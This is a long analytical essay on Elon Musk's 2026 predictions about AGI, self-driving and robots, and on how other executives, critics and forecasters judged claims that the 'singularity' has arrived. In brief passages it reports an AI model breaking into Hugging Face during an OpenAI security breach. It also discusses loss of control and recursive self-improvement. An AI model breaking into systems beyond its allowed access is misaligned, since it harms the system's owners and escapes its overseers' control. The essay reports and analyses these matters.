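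The forecast of AGI in 2026 will be harder to score, because it depends on how AI's abilities now compare with people's, and Musk's later statements are inconsistent. In a post on 31 August, he told Guillermo Rauch, who heads the software company Vercel, that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. He excluded only work that requires "shaping atoms". The Indian newspaper Free Press Journal lists fields he supposedly named, from coding to accounting, but it took the list from a summary circulating on X, and Musk's post doesn't include one.

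Twelve weeks later Musk announced that "unequivocal super intelligence has arrived". Superintelligence would include being superhuman at digital work, so either the August forecast came true more than a year early, or Musk meant something weaker by the word in November than it usually means. If the forecast did come true early, it would be the first miss in the table that came from expecting something too late rather than too soon.

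### Seven years of self-driving by Christmas

Electrek, a news site that covers electric cars, traces Musk's self-driving promises to 2016, when he announced that all Teslas had the hardware to drive themselves. Every year from 2019 to 2025, he claimed that self-driving would arrive by the end of the year.

Those seven misses should count as fewer than seven, because they probably all came from one mistaken belief, that the problem was nearly solved. But Musk repeated the forecast each year despite new evidence against that belief, which is arguably worse than making seven unrelated errors.

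Tesla's cars did begin to drive without supervision in 2026. As late as March, all of the roughly 30 robotaxis Electrek counted in Austin still needed a safety monitor inside, and most were idle most of the time. In August, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported that the Austin fleet seemed to be running fully autonomously. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) put Tesla's total of unsupervised miles at 380,000 in late July and more than a million by 3 September.

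On 2 December Tesla announced that its robotaxis had passed ten million autonomous miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla did not say whether this includes miles driven with a supervisor in the car. As of October, Tesla's best week for driverless miles was 558,000. At that pace, going from one million miles to ten million would have taken sixteen weeks, but only thirteen had passed since early September. So either the weekly mileage kept rising or the total includes supervised driving.

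Kothari puts the fleet at more than 1,300 vehicles. That is about a hundred times its size when it began carrying passengers, under supervision, in June 2025, but about 0.13% of the million Musk had expected in 2020.

### Scoring the other Davos promises

Musk made several other predictions at Davos, most of them about his own companies. These are easier to check than his predictions about intelligence, because it is fairly clear what would count as success.

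| Promise | Deadline | State in early December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis "very, very widespread" in the US | End of 2026 | Eight cities in Texas and Florida | Open, almost certain to miss |
| Supervised self-driving approved in Europe | February 2026 | National approvals from April; EU-wide vote pending | Missed |
| The same in China | About February 2026 | Musk still hoping for approval | Missed |
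| Full reuse of Starship | 2026 | One upper stage caught, none shown to fly again | Open, likely to miss |
| Optimus robots doing more complex factory work | End of 2026 | Little public evidence either way | Open, unclear |
| Humanoid robots on sale to the public | End of 2027 | First outside customers expected about then | Not yet due |
| Space the cheapest place to run AI | Early 2028, or 2029 at the latest | No result yet | Not yet due |

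Musk was firmest about robotaxis. He called self-driving "essentially a solved problem" and predicted, without hedging, that robotaxis would be "widespread." That word has no agreed meaning, but it is hard to apply to a service concentrated in two states. Coverage is also thin inside the service area. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion*, found only 34 cars serving Houston in October.

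That same month Musk said the race with Waymo, Google's sister company, "was never a real contest". He was replying to a chart that covered only Austin and showed Tesla with 438,000 driverless miles in a week and Waymo with 406,000. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) shows that the chart compared Tesla's best week ever with Waymo's average for April to June. Nationwide, Waymo had averaged 3.9 million miles a week, seven times Tesla's best. Musk's claims about the present may therefore need as much checking as his forecasts.

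Musk said "hopefully next month" about European approval of Tesla's supervised self-driving system, which requires a person behind the wheel to keep watching the road. The Netherlands became the first European country to approve it, in April. NL Times' *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Tesla had given the Dutch authority its own safety statistics, which independent researchers called misleading marketing. Finland and Italy followed in the last quarter of the year, according to 凤凰网科技's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026), a Chinese report on Tesla's shareholder meeting of 3 December. The European Transport Safety Council expects EU countries to vote soon, possibly on 15 December, according to its *Q&A* (2026). Musk's prediction was two months too early for the Netherlands and at least ten months too early for the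 EU as a whole.

Starship is the nearest thing to a success. SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket already lands its lower stage, but its upper stage burns up on every flight. Musk expects the cost of reaching space to fall by a factor of 100 once both stages of Starship can fly repeatedly. On 14 November, SpaceX caught a Starship upper stage in the arms of its launch tower for the first time, after 14 orbits, but lost the lower stage on the same mission. Greenwood notes in *What Elon Musk’s SpaceX Starship Catch Means for Moon Missions* that the catch did not prove that the recovered stage could fly again. The next flight will not prove it either, because SpaceX plans to use two new vehicles, Lausson (2026) reports in *Le vol 16 de la fusée géante Starship devait marquer un tournant*.

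Musk's forecasts for the humanoid robot Optimus are the hardest to score. In January he said some of the robots were doing simple tasks in Tesla's factory and would move on to more complex ones by the end of the year. In December he talked mainly about production. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026) reports that he expects a useful Optimus, made at scale, around the fourth quarter of 2027. If so, the robot is probably not doing much complex work at the end of 2026, though Tesla could have a few capable prototypes. The first outside customers, also due around the end of 2027, will mostly be industrial, whereas at Davos Musk had spoken of selling to the public by then.

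### The charge that the date always moves

Electrek says Musk routinely makes bold predictions that don't come true, then quietly changes them. By its account, he predicted AGI by 2025, then by 2026, and then said Tesla would be one of the companies to make it.

In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Gary Marcus (2026) argues that Musk's new prediction, from 31 August, only pushes the date of an old one from 2025 to 2027. Marcus opens with a long quotation that he presents as Musk's "bold new prediction", then reveals that it dates from April 2024. The 31 August prediction sounds much the same.

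The arithmetic mostly supports Marcus. In April 2024 the deadline was about 21 months away. At the end of August 2026, the new deadline was 16 months away. If the two forecasts are about the same thing, the predicted date had come only about five months closer in 29 months. In April 2024 Musk also forecast that AI would surpass humanity as a whole in five years. At Davos in January 2026, he said this was still "five years from now."

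But the two forecasts Marcus compares differ somewhat. The later one excludes physical work, which makes it easier to fulfil, but requires superhuman performance at everything else, which is arguably a higher bar than being smarter than any one person. Musk also has not always pushed the date back, since he had first brought it forward from 2029.

Marcus's stronger complaint is that Musk changes his forecasts quietly. Changing a forecast is not a fault in itself, and once 2025 had passed, Musk had to name a later date or give up on the idea. But he didn't mention the missed forecast at Davos or in the August post. If he had explained why 2025 was wrong, readers could judge whether 2027 corrects the mistake or repeats it.

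Marcus has tried to get Musk to bet on his forecasts. In June 2022, after Musk had written about AGI to Jack Dorsey, a founder of Twitter, *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) offered him a wager. Marcus offered $1 million against the April 2024 forecast, and within moments an investor, Damion Hankejh, proposed raising the stake to $10 million. Marcus put the larger bet to Musk in an open letter, *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*. He offered another $1 million against the forecast of August 2026. Marcus says Musk responded to neither $1 million offer.

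Musk would have lost the 2024 bet. His silence is only weak evidence that he doubted himself, because the $1 million stake was trivial for him. Tesla disclosed about $158 billion in pay for him for 2025 alone, roughly 158,000 times that amount. By staying silent, he avoided having to agree on terms. A bet needs a test that both sides accept in advance, and his forecasts have lacked one.

Marcus wrote on 2 September that AI had solved approximately none of ten challenges he set at the end of 2024, which include writing of Pulitzer Prize quality. He wrote this before the mathematical results that Musk was responding to in late November. The August forecast still has more than a year to run, so Marcus could be wrong about 2027 even though he was right about 2025.

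### Early, but right in direction?

Musk's defenders reasonably reply that he is usually late but often delivers. The podcast Sector M31 repeats a technology industry joke that his timelines come with an invisible asterisk saying to add three to five years. It also points out that he landed rockets backwards after people had called the idea nuts. Tesla did release the Cybertruck, though more than two years late.

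An early forecast can also be closer to the truth than a cautious one. David Chalmers wrote in 2010 that human-level AI before 2040 would surprise him. If it arrives in 2028, Musk's forecast of 2025 will have been three years early and Chalmers's at least twelve years late. Someone who ignored Musk because of his missed deadlines and trusted Chalmers would then be less prepared than someone who believed Musk.

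The events of 2026 support this reply quite strongly. In March, Electrek could still treat driverless Teslas as a failed promise, but by October they were covering more than half a million miles a week. SpaceX caught a ship returning from orbit. AI solved mathematics problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve. Musk was closer to being right about the general direction of all three than those who dismissed him.

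The reply does not support the January post, however, because "2026 is the year of the Singularity" is a claim about a date. If Musk is always a few years early, 2026 is probably not the year. Adding the joke's three to five years to his forecast of AGI in 2026 gives 2029 to 2031. His first deadline for robotaxis was about six years too early, and a delay that long would mean 2032.

Musk's forecasts about AI may be more reliable than his forecasts about cars. Robotaxis need factories, permits and the ability to handle unusual situations on the street, while a better AI model can reach millions of users on the day it is released. Most of the late projects were also his own, and people tend to be too optimistic about their own projects. His AI forecasts cover the whole industry, including companies that are ahead of his. One missed deadline is too little evidence to show whether his AI forecasts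 deserve less skepticism.

Musk may not be aiming at accuracy. He closed the Davos interview by saying that, for quality of life, it is better to be "an optimist and wrong rather than a pessimist and right". Anyone who plans around his dates has reason to adjust them for that optimism.

### What Musk stood to gain

Marcus's explanation is less innocent. He says the errors are always in the direction that raises the share prices of Musk's companies. Musk stood to gain or lose a lot of money depending on how people saw AI in 2026.

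Within days of the 4 January posts, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion. In February it merged with SpaceX, at a combined valuation of $1.25 trillion. Anyone who bought SpaceX shares after that was also investing in an AI lab, and SpaceX's public share offering made those shares available to ordinary investors. Musk's April 2024 forecast also came during fundraising. Morris notes that Musk was then trying to raise billions for xAI at a valuation of up to $18 billion.

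Tesla's value depends on the same story. Electrek put it at roughly $1.5 trillion in March, after a year in which deliveries fell 9% to 1.63 million cars and revenue fell about 3% to $94.8 billion. That is about $920,000 for every car delivered, which makes sense only if investors expect Tesla to become something other than a carmaker. Musk encourages that expectation, and said in December that Optimus might eventually bring in about 80% of Tesla's revenue. *特斯拉股东大会划重点*, by the Chinese business reporter 刘 (2026), put Tesla's value at about $1.68 trillion at the close of trading on the day of the shareholder meeting.

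In November 2025, Tesla's shareholders approved a pay package for Musk worth up to $1 trillion. Its targets include a million robotaxis in operation and ten million active subscriptions to the supervised driving software. In December 2026, Tesla had about 1,300 robotaxis and 1.7 million paying users of the software. Enthusiastic posts may help sell subscriptions, but they can't meet the robotaxi target, so this part of the package rewards Musk more for delivering than for predicting.

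Musk's companies also compete with each other over the promise of AI. Tesla investors have sued him, alleging that he used Tesla's resources and reputation to build up xAI, and Electrek reports that xAI has told its own investors it will make the AI for Optimus. A merger between Tesla and SpaceX might end that conflict. Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, said on 3 December that talks were making progress but had not produced an agreement. In a merger, the value investors place on each company's AI would affect how much of the combined firm its shareholders get.

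Musk's two short posts are unlikely to have raised much of xAI's $20 billion round, because investors must have settled most of it before xAI announced it a few days later. The posts could have helped with the merger and the share offering, which were still to come.

### What a motive can show

Musk's motive affects how much we should trust his word, but it isn't direct evidence about AI. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that AGI will arrive this year. If an expert with nothing to gain would announce it 80% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false, the expert's announcement should raise that estimate to 47%. If Musk would announce it 95% of the time if it were true and 80% of the time if it were false, because he gains either way, his announcement should raise the estimate only to about 12%. These figures are invented, but in general a strong motive makes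 testimony nearly worthless as evidence without making it evidence for the opposite. It is therefore also a mistake to conclude that there is no Singularity because Musk profits from saying there is one.

Musk's financial interest doesn't show that he is insincere. Someone who believed that AI would soon surpass everyone might well start an AI company, so his belief could explain his financial interest. He was making similar claims by 2017, years before xAI existed, and in 2023 he signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in the development of advanced AI. That would be an odd request from someone who only wanted to promote the technology, although a pause would also have held back the companies ahead of him.

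Some of Musk's posts fit a commercial motive better than others. He wrote "Welcome to the singularity" about version 15 of Tesla's driving software the day after Tesla began releasing it in North America. The claimed 25-fold improvement was Tesla's own comparison with its previous version on how well the software handles critical safety situations, not a comparison with human drivers. The Tesla post looks very much like advertising. "We have entered the Singularity" was a reply to a man who had relied heavily on Claude Code, a rival's product, for his holiday coding. Excitement about AI helps every company that sells it, including Musk's, but someone promoting his own products would more naturally have used one of them as the example.

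Tesla's spending is better evidence of Musk's sincerity than his posts are. The company has started making Optimus robots on a line in Fremont, California, with a target of a million a year, and has begun building a larger factory in Texas. Companies rarely spend like that on a forecast nobody inside believes. But Musk may have believed his self-driving forecasts just as firmly, and he was wrong seven years in a row.

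## Who agreed, who objected, and what do forecasters expect?

Musk stood to gain from the claim whether or not it was true, so other well-informed people's views of it matter more. Two of his rivals in AI also used the word "singularity" in 2026, and a third avoided it. The most detailed objections came from people outside the AI labs.

### The first weeks

On 10 January the blogger prinz (2026) complained in *The Gentle Singularity; The Fast Takeoff* that others, including Musk, had mindlessly copied the ideas of a June 2025 essay by Sam Altman. prinz also cited a remark by Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, that his company had begun to see glimpses of its AI systems improving themselves. Marcus, by contrast, later wrote that Altman was "simply aping Elon". Altman and Musk had each heard the other's claim, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent judgments would be.

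The novelist Robin Sloan wrote "AGI is here!" in a passage that Willison (2026) posted on 7 January, when Musk still expected AGI later in the year. Sloan calls language models "general" because they turned out to be useful for almost anything, whereas engineers built earlier landmark systems for one purpose each, such as playing Go or predicting the shapes of proteins. This definition requires breadth but no particular level of skill, so someone can accept it and still deny that AI matches people at everything.

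In the same week, some of the people best known for predicting an intelligence explosion were moving their dates later. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027* described AI taking over AI research in 2027. According to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, he and his co-authors now thought AI would probably learn to code autonomously in the early 2030s, and they forecast superintelligence for 2034.

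Moltbook drew more curiosity than agreement at the end of the month. Ma reports that Willison called it "the most interesting place on the internet right now". That is a weaker claim than Bill Lee's "We're in the singularity".

Malo Bourgon did not endorse Musk's claim, though he heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. In an email quoted in The Star's *Elon Musk says ‘singularity’ is here*, he wrote that it was difficult to know whether AI had reached that point. He worried that because of this difficulty, countries may not notice in time that they need an agreement. In the same article, Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book on the danger with Eliezer Yudkowsky, said the world could still decide to stop the race to superintelligence, which means he can't believe that a point of no return has passed.

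### Altman's gentle singularity

On 4 January 2025, exactly a year before Musk's two posts, Altman posted a six-word story on X: "near the singularity; unclear which side." The phrase "unclear which side" fits a black hole's event horizon, which an astronaut could cross without noticing, though Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman rings in 2025 with cryptic, concerning tweet* (2025) treated the story as a riddle.

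Five months later, Altman (2025) sounded sure. He wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." "Takeoff" is the usual name for the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Most of the essay describes how ordinary this feels. People still die of disease and robots do not walk the streets, and he expects that in the 2030s people will still love their families and swim in lakes. He writes that "the singularity happens bit by bit", as each wonder becomes routine and then expected.

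Altman described three loops that drive the process. In the first, researchers use AI to do AI research faster. He called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", though he conceded that it differs from an AI rewriting its own code unaided. In the second, AI earns money that pays for more data centers to run it. In the third, robots will eventually build other robots, along with the factories that make their chips. *Past the event horizon?* (Kahn, 2025) treats the horizon as the point at which AI begins to improve itself, a stronger claim than Altman's "larval" version.

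Vinge imagined a sudden break that nobody could miss. In Altman's version, people stay in charge and life looks normal while the change is under way. Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that, as a result, people could take each new ability as another sign that the transformation has arrived. This makes Altman's version easier to believe than Vinge's but much harder to refute.

A sudden break would require safeguards to be in place beforehand, while a gradual one would let people learn from their mistakes. Altman counts on this learning when he writes that society is resilient and adapts quickly. The blogger Zvi, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, objected that Altman was trying to convince readers everything would be fine when the default was for it not to be. The objection has force because a slow change can also end badly, especially if each step looks harmless.

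Marcus reasonably calls the essay self-contradictory. Altman says we have passed the event horizon, which is a definite boundary, but he also calls progress "one smooth curve" that looks vertical ahead and flat behind. No point on such a curve is special, so none could be the horizon. But Altman's forecast that 2026 would bring systems that can "figure out novel insights" held up well, as AI's mathematical discoveries that autumn fit the description.

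By July 2026, Altman was saying that the moment had come. "We are now, like, in the singularity," he said on the podcast Relentless, released on 25 July, and added, "This is the moment." Zahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, also quotes him as saying that he and his colleagues used to discuss it over lunch "in a very not-serious way". Reporters connected the remark with OpenAI's security breach a few days earlier, but in the passages they quoted, Altman did not cite the breach or any other evidence.

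### Foothills and exponentials

Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, closed his company's presentation at Google's developer conference on 19 May by saying, "We're at the foothills of the singularity." A few hours later he explained the line to Albergotti (2026) in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'*. To him, the singularity "means the era that we're in". He thought 2026 felt like the beginning because agents were becoming useful, coding was starting to work properly, and AI was speeding up parts of science and mathematics.

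Those two statements do not fit together well, since foothills come before the mountain and an era we are in has already begun. His later comments fit the foothills better. In an interview for Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), Hassabis still expected AGI around 2030, though he now thought 2029 possible. He described the present state as "soft self-improvement", by which he meant that coding agents make engineers much more productive. He also admitted choosing words that were "a little bit provocative" because he wanted governments and economists to start preparing. That motive is more public-spirited than raising a share price, but words he chose for their effect are still poor evidence of what he believes.

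He used the image again in a talk at Stanford, saying that in ten years people would realize they had been standing in the foothills (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). He also said that AGI could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, ten times faster. If the Industrial Revolution took about a century, that change would take about a decade, and nobody can confirm the claim until the decade is over.

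Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers the term "the AI exponential", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*. His argument depends on scaling laws, the measured relationship between how much computing power goes into a model and how capable it becomes. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he writes that more than a decade of evidence supports these laws. He thinks powerful AI, which he pictures as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", is likely if they continue for "only a year or two longer". In a February interview, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he had said it was just a few years away. This is a better claim than "we are in the singularity" because its condition and rough deadline make it possible to prove wrong.

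That summer Musk came close to giving a reason for his view. Axios quotes him as writing, "AI is already superhuman at many things. We are in the Singularity." But computers have always been superhuman at arithmetic, and have been at chess since the 1990s, so the first sentence can be true without supporting the second. Even in an article about the threshold these men say AI has reached, Axios notes that people still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computing.

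All four men lead or led companies that benefit when investors expect a lot from AI. They also see unreleased models months before anyone else, which is a good reason to listen to them. Hassabis and Amodei, the two who gave conditions or dates, were describing something that had not yet arrived.

### Marcus's case, definition by definition

After Altman's podcast, Marcus published the post *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*. His complaint that no executive has defined the term is mostly right, because Hassabis's "the era that we're in" is too vague to test. Marcus also considers other people's definitions and concludes that none has been met.

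He begins by saying that employers who boasted of replacing people with AI were quietly rehiring, and that the age of abundance Musk and Diamandis promise had not come. Both points are evidence against the view that the change is far along, but they are weaker evidence against Musk's claim that it is in its "very early stages", because abundance would presumably take years to follow.

On loss of control, Marcus replies that people can still shut AI off and that mainly greed stops them. He calls OpenAI's July breach a drill that a human had launched. Brian Jackson, a research director at Info-Tech Research Group, similarly told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the models had set no goals of their own and that OpenAI was able to shut them down. People have not merged with computers either, and Marcus does not think they have lost the ability to see ahead. These replies were still true in December.

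Marcus bases his main argument on Good's concept of an ultraintelligent machine. He calls the idea that AI has reached that level "laughable" and supports this with a list of ten tasks.

His ten tasks test whether AI outdoes people, but not whether it can design better AI. The closest task to building AI is writing a long computer program. His reply therefore covers most of the common definitions but leaves out self-improvement, which Chalmers thought central.

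Marcus also doubts that there will ever be a "single magic moment" that later generations call the Singularity, because intelligence has many dimensions and AI advances unevenly along them. Altman took a similar view in 2025. If such a moment does come, Marcus does not expect it this decade. He concedes that Hassabis's word, "foothills", is "safer".

### The ten tasks

The list comes from a bet that Marcus made on 30 December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out the terms. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, according to judges both men accept. He risks $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, with the money going to charity, so the odds are fair to him only if he has about a 91% chance of winning. In January 2025, however, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the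 bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance.

The judges may count a task as done even if nobody has done it, as long as it could be done with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. The right-hand column below is therefore a judgment, and the judges may disagree with it.

| Task | Can AI do it, as of early December 2026? |
|---|---|
| Watch a new film, follow the plot twists, know when to laugh, and summarize it without inventing anything | Unclear |
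| Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Probably |
| Write biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality without obvious inventions | Close |
| Learn almost any new video game in minutes or hours and solve its puzzles | Partly |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Probably |
| Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language | No good evidence |
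| Write Pulitzer-caliber books, fiction and non-fiction | No good evidence |
| Write Oscar-caliber screenplays | No good evidence |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries | Yes, if mathematics counts |
| Turn arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check | Probably |

Marcus wrote that current AI could do "no more than two" of these. That may have been fair in the summer, but mathematical results in the autumn made it outdated.

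The strongest candidates for the discovery task are AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November and its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October. The refutation fits "paradigm-shifting" especially well because computer scientists had assumed the hypothesis in many other results. The bet also requires "little or no human involvement". Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) reports that a Claude model found the core of the refutation with no human input. A strict judge could still object that there is no Nobel Prize for mathematics and that the task asks for science.

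The proof-checking task is a little less certain. Marcus and Brundage made it easier after a discussion between the mathematician Daniel Litt and Ernest Davis, who had framed the original challenge. AI now has to convert the proofs in 20 papers from different areas of mathematics into a form a computer can check, relying mostly on results that formal libraries already contain, and get all 20 right. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) notes that OpenAI's result came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Producing a checkable proof of something new is in some ways harder than translating an existing one, but a single bad translation would fail the task.

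Outside mathematics, the evidence is more mixed. Albergotti reports that Google's Antigravity 2.0 built a computer operating system by itself for less than $1,000, a remarkably low price, but nobody has shown that the code was free of bugs. Few human teams could meet that standard either. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard setup, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test. Those games are much smaller than most that people buy. Legal briefs are easier for an agent than obituaries because it can look up every case it cites, while the facts of a life are scattered and often disputed.

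By this count, AI can do about four of the ten tasks. Brundage could win even if AI doesn't write a great book or screenplay, but only if it does all eight of the others, so Marcus is still ahead with a year to go.

A commenter under the bet objected that the books, screenplays and discoveries require more than AGI and verge on superintelligence. That is a reasonable objection to a test for AGI, but Good's standard calls for tasks this hard, and AI has not written a book that ranks with the best. Still, "laughable" no longer seems the right word for the idea that machines surpass the best human minds at some of the hardest things those minds do.

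### Can a frozen model improve itself?

Two professors at the University of Sydney address the part of the definition that Marcus left out. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*, point out that a language model is "frozen in time" once training ends. Its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds, stay fixed while people use it. The model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from the episode. Making a smarter model requires another training run, with new data, tens of thousands of chips and people to organize it. They accept that AI helps by writing code and generating training data, but they say humans start every training run.

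The facts are right, but they do not rule out an intelligence explosion. Good's machine designs a successor and does not have to rewrite itself. An AI that did all the work of planning and training its successor would fit his description, even if every model in the chain had frozen weights. It would also matter little if a human started the process. The deciding factor is how much of the work people still do in each round, which cannot be inferred from the weights being frozen.

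Riemer and Peter also argue that AI cannot "surpass" people because there is "no single ladder" that both are climbing. Machines greatly exceed us at some tasks and are hopeless at others that any child can do. But Good's definition doesn't require a single scale, only a comparison between machines and people at each activity. This unevenness does help explain why informed people disagree so sharply, since looking at mathematics gives the opposite impression from looking at a child's puzzle.

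The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has written about superintelligence for decades, took a middle position. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes him as seeing the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement. But he thought AI still could not keep learning, so working with it was like having a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". This version of the frozen-weights objection is more useful because it describes a practical handicap that engineers might remove.

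The Week reports that Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up". Huang profits from enthusiasm about AI at least as much as Musk does, so he had a commercial reason to agree, although fear of runaway machines could also bring regulation that hurts sales. The technology executive Robert Szczerba conceded that a gentler singularity might be under way but saw no evidence of a runaway cycle beyond human control.

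### What forecasters expect, and of what

Forecasts about AI often seem to disagree more than they do because they are about different events. In a 2023 survey of 1,714 AI researchers, respondents gave machines a 50% chance of outdoing people at all tasks by 2047, but a 50% chance of fully automating all occupations only by 2116. Wesney (2026), in *Futures of Intelligence*, attributes this gap of about seventy years to the definition alone.

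The Forecasting Research Institute regularly polls AI experts and superforecasters, who have excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Its April and May 2026 survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the expert panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, if that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, and the superforecasters' median is 2047. Multiplying the experts' medians gives about a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050, though this method is only a rough approximation.

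The institute also asked how large AI's impact would be by 2040. That question is closer to a forecast of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI would rank with electricity, 24% with agriculture and 11% with the rise of humans. The last two add up to about a one in three chance of an impact at least as large as agriculture's.

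The panel may have been too cautious. It forecast the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours, up from the 1.5 hours AI could manage when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the testing organization METR estimated 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos. AI had made most of eight months' expected progress in under three weeks. One benchmark proves little about 2050, but an error in this direction should make the panel's forecasts of later dates less convincing.

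The AI Futures Project forecasts much earlier dates. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading lab would rather fire all its human programmers than stop using it for coding. AI Futures Project (2026) describes a simple way to estimate the date. It subtracts 1 from the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the labs, and assumes that the result keeps doubling at a steady pace. Kokotajlo's middle estimates were a speed-up of 2 in mid-2026, a doubling time of five months and a speed-up of 20 at the milestone. The speed-up minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the milestone in spring 2028.

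The milestone's date depends heavily on how much AI speeds up work at the start of the forecast, which nobody knows well. Anthropic's employees estimated a fourfold speed-up, which would bring the milestone forward to the second half of 2027. METR had measured a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, in a study that it thinks understated the effect because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.04 would delay the milestone until 2030. All these dates assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government or agreement slowing it down.

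Kokotajlo has moved his dates both later and earlier. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) shows that his median for AGI or an intelligence explosion moved from 2028 in April 2025 to the end of 2030 by January 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that by spring he had brought his date for the Automated Coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). The team's mid-2026 update made its dates slightly earlier still, and found that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. Shifts of a year or more within months show how uncertain such dates are. But the team publishes its reasons for each change, which Musk did not do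 when his 2025 deadline passed.

Metaculus, a website that combines many volunteers' forecasts, has forecasts for two versions of AGI. In the February 2026 figures that Wesney gives, forecasters expected "weakly general" AI in February 2028 and "general" AI in July 2033. The second version is stricter partly because it includes physical work, such as assembling a model car from a kit.

AI's rapid progress in mathematics that autumn was a major reason the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel moved his forecast for superintelligence earlier. Earlier in the year, he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel wrote that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Two weeks later, in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should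 do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would yield AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

Patel and Erdil may be closer than those dates suggest, because full automation includes physical work and has to spread through the whole economy. But they still disagree about how far success in mathematics carries over to other fields. A computer can check a proof within minutes or hours, so an AI can make thousands of attempts and keep the one that works. In AI research, testing an idea may take an expensive training run, and in most other fields feedback is even slower.

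| Forecaster | Made | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, in Wesney | February 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | February 2028 |
| Metaculus, in Wesney | February 2026 | "General" AI, including some physical work | July 2033 |
| AI Futures Project (Kokotajlo) | Spring 2026 | A lab would sooner fire its programmers than give up AI | Mid-2028, slightly earlier by summer |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
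| Hassabis, in Axios | May 2026 | AGI | About 2030, perhaps 2029 |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Intelligence explosion before 2029 | About 20% |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 |

None of these forecasts puts its event in 2026. The dates in the spring surveys are probably too late, since the surveys predate the autumn's results. But Patel wrote after most of those results and still expected AI to need a couple of years to match the best AI researchers.

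## Has AI begun to improve itself?

Patel singled out AI researchers because their job is to build better AI. A machine that matched them could design its own successor, as in Good's argument. This process, in which AI repeatedly builds better AI with little human help, is called recursive self-improvement. In March 2026 Musk said it was already under way.

In a live interview with Diamandis, which the podcast Moonshots published on 17 March, Musk said that "we've been in recursive improvement for a while". He then asked whether Diamandis meant without a human in the loop. Diamandis said he did, and Musk made a more modest claim, that people are "gradually getting less and less in the loop" but the process is "not yet fully automated". He thought it might be by the "end of this year, but not later than next year", meaning the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest. The summary above the podcast's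 transcript mistakenly gives the date as the end of 2024, though the interview took place in 2026.

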